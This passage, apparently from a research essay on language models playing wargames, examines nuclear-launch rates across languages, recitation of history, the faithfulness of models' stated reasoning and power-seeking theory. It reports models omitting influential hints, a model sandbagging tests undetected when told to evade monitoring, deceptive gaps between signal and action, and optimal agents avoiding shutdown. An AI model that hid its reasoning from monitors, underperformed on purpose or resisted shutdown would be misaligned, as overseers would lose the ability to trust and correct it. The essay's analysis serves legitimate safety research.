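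The other four models nearly always launched, which left little room for the language to reduce launches. Touchent concludes that Japanese reduces launches only in models that already sometimes hold back in English. But holding back in English isn't always enough. When it was winning, Gemini 3 Flash launched in 79 per cent of English runs and 85 per cent of Japanese runs.

### The language of the reasoning

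Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so the Japanese version may have been subtly more peaceful. Touchent therefore ran a second experiment with Sonnet in the winning situation, varying both the language of the prompt and the language the model had to reason in. Each combination had 30 runs.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
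| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

With the English prompt, Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. A faulty translation can't explain the difference, because the model read the same English description of the game in both cases. These figures aren't comparable with those in the first experiment, because telling Sonnet to reason in English itself made it launch more often.

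The language of the prompt mattered less. The difference between 93 and 80 per cent could easily be due to chance. But when Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, it launched 11 times with the English prompt and twice with the Japanese one, a difference that would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. Touchent's evidence suggests that the language of reasoning was the main influence, but the language of the prompt probably had some effect too.

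Sonnet also wrote about morality, although the prompt never mentioned ethics or civilians. Touchent searched the model's explanations for moral terms, such as "genocide", "civilians" and "excessive". In the winning situation of the first experiment, these terms appeared in 80 per cent of the Japanese explanations, 93 per cent of the French ones and 43 per cent of the English ones. They were also associated with restraint within English:

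| Sonnet's English explanations when winning | Launched | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| With moral terms | 1 | 12 |
| Without moral terms | 11 | 6 |

Touchent acknowledges that the association can't show that moral reasoning stopped the launches. Touchent compiled the list of terms after reading the explanations, which makes a strong association easier to find. The answer format also put the chosen action before the explanation. If Sonnet followed that order, it wrote the moral terms after choosing, although it may have done some hidden reasoning first.

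In other cases, too, moral language and restraint did not occur together. When Sonnet was losing, it once called the question "moral, not strategic" in an English explanation but launched anyway. In Japanese, Gemini 3.1 Pro held back without using moral language, saying that conventional forces were enough to secure victory.

Touchent attributes the Japanese effect to Japan's memory of the atomic bombings. Japanese has a prefix, *hibaku*, for people and things exposed to the bomb, including pianos, trams and trees, while English needs a phrase. Yet the models almost never mentioned this history. The Japanese name for Hiroshima appeared once in 8,646 explanations. Touchent takes this as a sign that the models had absorbed a way of talking about nuclear weapons without recalling particular facts.

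This explanation is plausible, but Touchent couldn't inspect the training text. It also doesn't explain why Sonnet was equally restrained in French when it was winning. English may be the unusual language, perhaps because so much writing about game theory is in English and treats a nuclear strike as just another move. Replacing the nuclear weapon with a biological one would help separate the explanations, because the difference between Japanese and English should then shrink if the memory of Hiroshima is responsible.

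### Neither simple imitation nor simple pursuit of victory

A player that cared only about winning would make the same decision in every language whenever one option gave it a better chance. The winning situation is a poor test of this, because Sonnet could also guarantee victory by choosing level 8. The opponent could gain ground only by choosing a higher level than Sonnet, and it could not go above 8. A player that wanted only to win would therefore have had no reason to prefer either option, and the language could have influenced its choice without affecting its chance of winning.

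The situation in which the two sides are even is a better test. If both sides chose level 8, as the opponent had done on the previous turn, the game would end in a draw. Launching would guarantee victory, but Sonnet didn't launch in 25 of 30 Japanese runs. Opus even accepted certain defeat in 17 of the 30 Japanese runs in which it was losing, and in one of them explained that using nuclear weapons would cross a moral line. The pursuit of victory alone can't explain these choices.

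Fixed habits can't explain them either. Sonnet launched more often the more it needed to, as a goal-directed player would. If Japanese text simply made launching unlikely, Sonnet should rarely have launched in any of the three situations.

These results fit a player that wants to win but is reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and whose reluctance depends on the language. They would also fit the skilled imitator discussed earlier, whose character changes with the language. The experiment therefore rules out only the simplest versions of both explanations.

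The models that almost always launched are harder to interpret. Launching didn't improve their chances when they were already winning, though it looks like a determined pursuit of victory. GPT-5.2 argued that any other move could leave "residual uncertainty" if the opponent matched its pressure, but under the rules an opponent that did so would have gained nothing. Sonnet also wrote in English that launching removed all uncertainty, and called it the "dominant strategy", game theory's term for an option that is best whatever the opponent does. Level 8 was just as safe as launching, so the models may have been repeating a familiar argument without checking whether it applied.

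### Reciting history

Repeating a familiar pattern when the situation calls for something else is a form of recitation. A striking example is that France always invaded Russia in League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames. League and Dawson don't say how many games they ran or which model they used. An invasion might also have made sense in some of those games, so the evidence would be more convincing if France had invaded when doing so clearly served no purpose.

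Recitation doesn't necessarily make a model more aggressive. A model that recited the Cuban Missile Crisis would reach a settlement, but it would still be unreliable, because it would seek the same settlement even if the opponent had no intention of honouring it.

The best-known tests of whether models recite instead of reasoning come from *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which changed the rules of 11 familiar kinds of task. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that the models understood the new rules. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on four tasks in 2023, when it was prompted to reason step by step.

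| Task and change | Usual rules | Changed rules | Understood the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers in base 9 instead of 10 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predict a program's output when lists start at 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal after swapping knights and bishops | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Complete a set in a card game after reversing one rule | 100% | 61% | 96% |

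When the knights and bishops started on different squares from usual, GPT-4 always identified their positions correctly but judged openings only slightly better than chance. It could state the new rule but not apply it reliably. It also did better when the new conditions were more common. In arithmetic, it scored higher in base 16 (74 per cent), which is common in computing, than in base 9, which is much closer to ordinary base 10.

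However, GPT-4 did more than recite. After seeing 16 worked examples, it got 88 per cent of the base-9 additions right. Models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do better under the changed ones. The researchers conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. A model playing a wargame could likewise follow history in its opening moves and adapt later.

### Newer models

Recitation remains a problem in more recent models, at least when they answer without extended reasoning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 well-known riddles and altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which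 is three days after Friday, so no trick is needed to explain it.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. To measure memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. A wargame that closely resembles a famous crisis but differs in one crucial fact could mislead a model in the same way.

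Gemini 3.1 Pro usually noticed when a riddle no longer had a trick, but each of the other eight models looked for one in more than a third of cases. All nine answered with extended reasoning turned off, so they might have done better with it on.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested how well models chose the best move in 1,500 chess positions. A third of the positions were common in games between expert players, a third came from playing random legal moves, and a third came from scattering pieces across the board. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all played worse as the positions became less familiar. In the scattered positions, they did about as badly as random play when they used little or no extended reasoning.

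The models also made many more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions. Pleiss and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence, because the rules of chess are the same in every position. GPT-5 played better when allowed to reason for longer, but each additional token of reasoning helped relatively less in unfamiliar positions.

Repeating patterns from text can also look like strategy. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating was always better, including in the last round. Qwen3-32B, a small open model, always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of the final ones. Defecting at the end is a familiar result in the ordinary game, where the opponent has no later chance to retaliate, but here it only lowered the model's score. A similar habit could have contributed to GPT-5.2's nuclear strikes near the deadlines in Payne's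 tournament, although those deadlines also gave it a real reason to strike.

A model can fail to adapt even when it has the necessary skill, and a small change in wording may determine whether it uses that skill. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) tested models trained on other models' written reasoning. On questions such as "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?", they normally went straight to an answer. Making them begin with a word such as "Okay" encouraged them to check and revise their work, which raised performance by up to 60 per cent.

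Models can also fail for reasons other than memorising a particular text. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested them on the effects of policies that researchers had already studied. They were no more accurate on widely cited studies, but had trouble when the result was counter-intuitive. In one famous experiment, daycare centres fined parents for collecting their children late, and more parents came late as a result. Only 39 per cent of the models' answers about this experiment were right. If models make similar errors in wargames, the cause may be a general assumption, such as that threats make opponents back down, rather than memory of a specific war.

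### Finding where recitation begins

League and Dawson propose starting with a wargame that matches the historical record and gradually changing it until the model stops following history. They would also vary how much the model knows about the state of the game, since they expect more detailed information to encourage new strategies. In the Napoleonic game, they might first weaken the French army, then make Russia an ally, and finally give France everything it wanted without a war. A player pursuing France's interests should call off the invasion at some point, while one repeating what happened historically would invade anyway.

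The researchers would also need to check that the model had understood each change, as in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, and to run the game with extended reasoning both on and off. Otherwise, they might mistake a misunderstanding or a hasty answer for recitation.

Even then, the design of the game could mislead them. In another of Bin Tareaf's experiments, 24 players met in pairs and tried to agree on a name from a list of ten. With several models, the first 20 pairs all agreed on the first name in the list. Every player had seen the names in the same order, but Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the models were reproducing a well-known experiment instead of negotiating. When each player received its own shuffled list, the same models took between 75 and 129 meetings to establish a shared name. Similarly, if every briefing in a Napoleonic game lists Russia first among France's possible targets,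 France might invade Russia every time just because it is listed first.

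## Do a model's stated reasons explain its moves?

Models in wargames usually give reasons for their moves, and researchers often quote them as evidence of strategy. But a stated reason can relate to a move in several ways. The text might cause the move, so that a different analysis would have led to a different choice. The briefing might instead produce both the text and the move, without one causing the other. The text might also justify a choice that the model had in effect already made. For example, a model that invaded Russia only because it came first in a list could still write a persuasive paragraph about the balance of power in Europe.

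Any model trained on strategic writing can talk fluently about credibility or deterrence, and sometimes the researchers ask for it, so such talk alone doesn't show why a model made a move. Payne describes the models as invoking credibility spontaneously, and counts 9.2 references to it per game for Claude, 6.8 for Gemini and 4.1 for GPT-5.2. But every model had instructions to assess its opponent's credibility on every turn.

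Gemini's references to unpredictability also came partly from its briefing, which gave State Beta's unpredictable leader an "intuitive with bravado" style. Gemini repeated that phrase in its reflections. It called its unpredictable reputation "a tool, not just a trait", which reminds Payne of Richard Nixon's "madman theory", the idea that opponents give way to a leader who seems capable of anything. The briefing doesn't explain everything, because every model played both leaders, yet Gemini presented unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of turns and GPT-5.2 never did.

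### Altering the reasoning

The most direct way to test whether a model's reasoning causes its choice is to change the reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut models' reasoning short or inserted errors and found that the models could still reach the correct answer. In those cases, the answer didn't depend much on the written reasoning. The effect of these changes varied greatly from task to task, so a result from arithmetic may not apply to a wargame.

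Even if removing a model's written reasoning changes its answer, the reasoning may not accurately explain that answer. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing more text gives it more computation to use, regardless of the content. Davies and Bearman (2026) describe such reasoning as scaffolding in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They also discuss a model that hides information in its choice of words, which researchers can test for by paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether performance drops. They conclude that no single test catches every kind of unfaithful reasoning (reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer).

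In some wargame experiments, changing what a model wrote before it moved evidently changed its moves. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English, and Elbaum and Panter more than halved Mistral's escalation score by making it write about de-escalation first. But the strategic case for a launch is the same in Japanese and English, so any reasons Sonnet gave for its choice would have left out something that affected it.

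### Planting a hint

Another test checks whether a model mentions an influence that researchers know about. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as an answer suggested by the user. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) is the best-known test of whether models acknowledge hints that influence them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this test Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more honest. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing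 so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The results varied much more than the earlier figures suggested. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 39.7 per cent of the hints that changed its answers, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9 per cent. Models also acknowledged more of the hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user (53.9 per cent) than of those that appealed to consistency (35.5 per cent). These figures depend partly on how the cases are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

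Young also searched for words that acknowledged a hint, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. The reasons that wargame researchers quote are usually part of the answer. Payne's models wrote their reflections and rationales in response to questions, so these texts may leave out influences that would have appeared in private reasoning.

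Models can give unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for this on standard questions, for example by checking whether models used different arguments to support the same answer to contradictory questions. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but still not entirely so.

The hint test is becoming less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores a hint has nothing to disclose. Newer models may also reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests undetected. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden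 in ordinary-looking text. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, although Argon's reasoning remains readable. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less of it in more powerful models. The three companies measure these things differently, so their results aren't directly comparable.

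Researchers could also put a hint in a wargame, such as a remark that the previous commander had favoured a nuclear strike. They could run the same turn many times with and without the remark, then check whether the models whose moves changed ever mentioned it. Payne's deadlines are a rough substitute for this test. Before its last-turn nuclear strike in the mineral dispute, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", which is the factor Payne believes changed its behaviour. But a deadline is a reasonable justification for a desperate move, and a model might be less likely to mention an influence that sounds foolish.

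### Predicting moves from reasons

A stated reason can be useful even if it isn't a complete account of what happened inside the model. In Dennett's terms, an observer who reads the reasons should be able to forecast the next move better than one who doesn't. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave another model, the predictor, a question and the first model's answer to it, and asked how the first model would answer a slightly different question. The predictor did this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is

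NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the explanation has removed a third of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the errors in predicting the models' answers. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from a different model that had given the same answer, even a stronger one. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack, and it is the best recent evidence that stated reasons at least partly reflect how a model decides.

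Some explanations were badly misleading. For GPT-5.2, 7.7 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, the model let a vehicle continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although an observer who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would not.

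These results don't show that the explanations caused the answers. Mayne and colleagues varied whether models gave the answer or the explanation first, and an explanation written after an answer can describe the criteria behind it without having caused it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical and argues that existing tests of faithfulness aren't suitable for models' explanations of themselves. Testing is difficult because the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again, and because asking for an explanation may change the decision. In a wargame, a request for strategic analysis might therefore produce some of the strategy that researchers then report.

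Nobody appears to have measured this kind of gain in a long wargame. Measuring it wouldn't be difficult, since Payne's records already contain the reasons and the moves. A predictor could read the first eight turns of a game, with or without the model's private reasons, and forecast the ninth. Replaying that turn with a new deadline or payoff would be a stricter test, because a model with steady habits is easy to predict without any explanation.

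### Payne's three phases

Payne designed the tournament partly to find out whether a model's reasons inform its decisions. On each turn, the model wrote an assessment of the situation, which Payne calls the reflection. It received this text word for word before making its forecast, and received both texts before choosing a signal and an action. It also had to write a "consistency statement" justifying the action in light of the forecast.

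Payne notes that a model had to write its reflection before making its decision. This rules out the simplest kind of rationalisation, in which a model picks a move and then invents a reason for it. But the model received the same briefing before all three phases. If a briefing about a failing alliance makes an aggressive move likely, it also makes an anxious analysis of credibility likely, and the analysis would come first even if deleting it would not change the move. The model produced its consistency statement in the same response as its decision, so the order of the phases does not rule out this kind of rationalisation for that statement.

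Payne offers three pieces of evidence that the reasons did inform the moves. The first is that the models that forecast their opponents' actions more accurately finished higher. Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on the ladder, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. With only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. A model could also be good at both forecasting and fighting without using its forecasts to choose its moves.

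The second piece of evidence is that Claude's words matched its behaviour. It explained that threatening cities showed resolve "without actually using strategic weapons", and it never went beyond such threats. This makes its explanation useful for predicting its moves. But training might have given Claude both a reluctance to destroy cities and a habit of writing about restraint, in which case neither would have caused the other. The third, that gaps between signals and actions followed patterns, is weaker still, because habits also produce patterns.

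Payne's evidence against a link between stated reasons and moves comes from GPT-5.2's open-ended games. The model described its deteriorating position accurately but responded with restraint. In one game it wrote that its awareness was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms". When models identified that they were losing and escalated, GPT-5.2's actions averaged 318 on the escalation ladder, compared with 411 to 415 for Claude and Gemini. Under a deadline, GPT-5.2's actions matched its analysis much more closely.

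This is less of a contradiction than Payne suggests. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 gave its objective as reversing its territorial losses "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". A player with that objective might well accept a slow defeat while it still had time to recover. Its moves conflicted with the objective of winning that Payne expected it to have, but not obviously with the one it stated.

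A better test would replay a turn with a different reflection. Let x be the briefing and the history of the game, r the model's own reflection, and r′ a substitute. The effect of the substitution on nuclear strikes is

P(strike | x, r′) − P(strike | x, r)

Suppose a model strikes in 60 of 100 replays when it is given its own reflection, and in 58 of 100 when that reflection is replaced with one arguing for a blockade. The reflection probably has little effect on whether the model strikes. If the model strikes in only 10 replays after the replacement, the reflection has a large effect.

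Even a large effect wouldn't show that the model was pursuing victory, because an imitator also continues whatever text comes before the move. To distinguish the two, the substitute analysis could keep the belligerent tone but add a fact that makes a strike useless, such as the enemy having already evacuated the base. A player using its analysis to win should then call off the strike, while one continuing the tone would probably go ahead.

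### Is a gap between signal and action deception?

Payne treats gaps between what the models announced and what they did as evidence of deception. The table shows how often each model's action came within 50 points of its signal, which Payne counts as a match.

| Model | Fell short of signal | Matched | Exceeded signal | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5% | 71.7% | 17.8% | +27 |
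| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.8% | 50.0% | 24.2% | +14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8% | 75.3% | 9.9% | −8 |

The gaps between Claude's signals and its actions are the most suggestive. Payne argues that Claude built trust by keeping its word when the stakes were low and then exploited it. Payne's evidence is that Claude exceeded its signals in most of its actions above 200, including 60 per cent of those above 500.

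Part of this pattern comes from how Payne measured it. The lower rungs are close together, so if a model announced a formal protest (3) and then sent troops across the border (50), its action would count as matching its announcement. Most of the nuclear rungs are at least 75 points apart, so an action just one rung above the one it announced would usually count as a mismatch.

Grouping the turns by the severity of the action also exaggerates the pattern. If a model's actions differed from its signals at random, equally often in each direction, its most severe actions would tend to be more severe than it had signalled, and its mildest would tend to be milder. The model would then seem to bluff when the stakes were low and strike without warning when they were high, even if it had no such plan. Claude exceeded its signals more often than it fell short of them overall, so chance may not explain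 the whole pattern. Grouping the turns by the signal instead would be fairer.

Accidents may also have inflated the gaps between signals and actions. Payne's list of GPT-5.2's signals and actions before one of its all-out nuclear wars ends with a signal of 725 and an action of 1,000, but an accident caused that whole gap. If the overall figures count accidents this way, the 46 turns with accidents could account for up to about two fifths of the roughly 105 actions that exceeded their signals.

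Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) say in *Lessons from a Chimp* that a deceiver must mislead another agent while privately keeping an accurate picture of the truth. A mismatch between signal and action does not establish this. Payne's models chose a signal before an action, so a model could have meant what it announced and then changed its decision. Random sampling could also produce a mismatch. When Gemini's actions did not match its signals, they went too far about as often as they fell short, which could reflect either deliberate unpredictability or simple inconsistency.

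The rules gave the models little opportunity to deceive opponents about their next move. Players saw each other's signals only after both had moved, so a false signal couldn't hide an attack and could only affect the player's reputation on later turns.

The largest quoted gap between Claude's signal and its action came on turn 40 of a game against GPT-5.2, when it signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) and then threatened the enemy's cities (850). Turn 40 was the last possible turn, so the signal could not have misled GPT-5.2 then or later. Payne also quotes a passage as Claude acknowledging a strategy of exceeding its signals. But in that passage Claude wrote that it was going beyond the action it had predicted from its opponent, which the consistency statement required it to explain.

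GPT-5.2's surprise attack on Gemini is a better candidate. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. Gemini noted the mismatch, judged that GPT-5.2 was bluffing again and predicted another conventional attack. GPT-5.2 then chose its nuclear campaign. Payne writes that it "weaponized" its reputation for restraint, but elsewhere leaves open whether this was intentional. A private note from turn 18 about making the threat look empty would be much stronger evidence of intent than the sequence of moves.

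Conditional threats gave the models more room to deceive because they concerned future turns. GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and Claude made 34, and Payne says that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to back its threats with matching action. But opponents de-escalated after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's, so Claude gained little immediate benefit from being more reliable.

A controlled experiment could let opponents read the model's signals before they move in half of the games, but not in the other half. A model that uses signals to deceive should send more misleading ones when opponents can act on them. If gaps between its signals and its moves are equally common when nobody will read the signals, deception is a poor explanation for them.

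### Lessons from ape language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute want this kind of control in research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want an AI to have. They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but researchers had no estimate of how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly requesting an orange. Terrace's statistical analysis of the results showed that trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

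Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research makes similar mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes, leaving out control conditions and using words that imply intentions. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. The researchers then warned that models can strategically hide their abilities, but the result could equally show that models follow instructions. In another study, researchers counted unexpected chess moves as attempts to cheat, although the model might have just played badly.

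Their criticism applies to parts of Payne's work. The models produced about 780,000 words, of which Payne quotes a small, vivid selection. Payne calls Claude "a calculating hawk" and Gemini "the madman", and says that finding deception and reasoning about other minds in the transcripts is "not anthropomorphism, but direct observation". But Payne directly observed only text, some of which the prompts had asked for. Payne also counted signals, forecasts and moves over 329 turns and published the code and results, so other researchers can check whether the quotations are typical.

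*Lessons from a Chimp* considers the objection that a single example is enough when the possible harm is catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk, but compare relying on them to judging a tennis player by one bad line call. The player may have cheated or made a mistake, and only a repeated pattern would show which. Another objection is that models write openly about their schemes. The researchers agree that this is suggestive, but reply that written reasoning may only partly reflect the process that produced an answer.

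Mayne and colleagues' later results suggest that models' stated reasons contain information about their decisions, so researchers shouldn't dismiss the reasons just because they are incomplete. A single case can also show what a model is capable of, though not its tendencies or motives. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which proves that it can do so in a game. To learn why, researchers would have to replay the turn many times, with and without the briefing's demand for "decisive nuclear action", and check whether the stated reasons changed along with the moves.

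## Do systems trained to win adopt destructive strategies?

Nobody trained the chatbots in Payne's tournament to win wars, so it is hard to say what objective, if any, guided their moves. Other systems have a known objective, because their designers built or trained them to win a particular game, election or market. If pursuing victory leads to destruction, the effect should be clearest in these systems.

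The theoretical claim is narrower than it often sounds. An optimiser is a system that chooses whichever action it expects to serve its objective best, and it has no taste for destruction as such. Suppose that winning is worth V, that a destructive action raises the probability of winning by Δp, and that the action destroys things to which the objective assigns a total value of L. The optimiser takes the action when

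Δp·V > L

If winning is worth 100 points and a nuclear strike raises the chance of winning from 60 to 61 per cent, the strike adds one point to the expected score. An optimiser scored only on victory would therefore launch it, however many people it would kill, but would not if the score also deducted two points for the casualties. Some destruction makes a strike less useful even when only victory counts, because it hurts the player's own chance of winning. For example, a wrecked port can't supply the player's army next month.

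### Power as a means to other ends

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with so many final goals. For example, a general who wants to conquer a province and one who wants to defend it both need fuel, intact forces and the freedom to choose their next move. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro both argued that power is one of these shared intermediate goals. Critics replied that they were projecting human instincts onto machines.

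Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this dispute into mathematics. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and each action sets the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state s as

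POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V* is the most reward an agent can collect from s onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front converts a total into an average per step.

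Power here means the ability to achieve many different goals, and it grows with the agent's options. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state in which the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

Turner and colleagues' main result generalises a counting argument. A game might, for example, settle permanently into one of three states, with the agent switched off in one and still running in the other two. Three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways, and being switched off gets the highest reward in only two of them. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward therefore avoids being switched off in the other four. If there were a thousand states and the agent were switched off in only one,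 it would avoid that state under 99.9 per cent of the assignments. Turner and colleagues apply the general result to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's real score.

The theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that always knows its current state, and a perfectly optimal policy. They also require certain symmetries between the agent's options. "Most reward functions" means most of the ways of shuffling rewards among states, which is not how developers choose rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, and that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments.

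*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result beyond optimal decision-makers to those that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. These include any whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. An imitator that ignored payoffs wouldn't qualify on that ground. A chatbot that switches from conquest to peacemaking when its instructions change seems a better candidate, though its fit with the theorem depends on how reliably instructions steer it.

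None of this proves that optimisers destroy things. Turner and colleagues consider a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Their results suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it would remove options. By the same reasoning, a power-seeking state would usually rather capture a city than flatten it. Competition can give an agent a reason to harm others, since a rival may control resources the agent could use or be able to shut it down. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

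### A winner that cooperates

A small repeated game shows why winning need not involve aggression. In each round, two states each choose whether to hold fire or raid the other. Each earns 3 points if both hold fire and 1 if both raid. If only one raids, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

Four players face one another in ten-round matches. Two are raiders, which always raid. The other two are retaliators, which don't raid in the first round and then copy their opponent's previous move.

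| Player | Points against retaliators | Points against raiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each retaliator | 30 | 9 + 9 | 48 |
| Each raider | 14 + 14 | 10 | 38 |

The retaliators finish first on points, although neither outscores an opponent in any match. They draw 30–30 with each other and lose 14–9 to each raider. If the organisers counted matches won instead, the same moves would put the raiders first, with two wins each. Payne's territory rule resembles counting wins, because one side could gain ground only if the other lost it.

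How well cooperation scores also depends on the other players. A lone retaliator among three raiders would score 27 points, while each raider would score 34. It also matters whether a player knows when the match will end. A player that knew it would end after ten rounds could score 32 points against a retaliator by holding fire for nine rounds and raiding in the last. If each round is instead followed by another with probability δ, holding fire throughout scores an average of 3/(1 − δ) against a retaliator, while raiding throughout scores 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding fire scores higher whenever δ is above one half.

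### Eurisko's fleets

The best-known case of a program winning a wargame with methods that people found shocking is Eurisko's 1981 victory in an American tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction game in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the program's creator, the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had never played the game.

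Eurisko learned from simulated battles, not from human games or a collection of text. In *EURISKO*, Lenat describes adding 146 concepts from the rulebook by hand, as well as a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and tried to derive new design rules from the differences between winners and losers. Johnson puts the number of battles at about 10,000.

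The game's publishers had calculated that about twenty huge ships would be best, and most players brought something similar. Eurisko ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small missile launchers. A typical battle went like this:

| Exchanges of fire | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |
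| 5 | Not given | 0 |

Eurisko lost at least 50 ships to destroy 20. A real admiral would hesitate to accept such losses, but the tournament fully restored the winner's fleet after every battle. The strategy was good only because of this rule. In the first exchange, the 20 enemy ships sank about 15 of Eurisko's 96 ships and lost about five. If the 46 survivors had had to fight a fresh fleet of 20 at the same rates, they would have lost about 15 ships in the first exchange, sunk two or three, and almost certainly lost the battle.

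The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit. Eurisko had found the idea when a lifeboat survived many rounds of a simulated battle after the rest of its fleet was gone. In the final, Lenat pointed out to the opponent that if Eurisko were losing, it could leave only this ship at the front, withdraw and repair the others, and start the battle again as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

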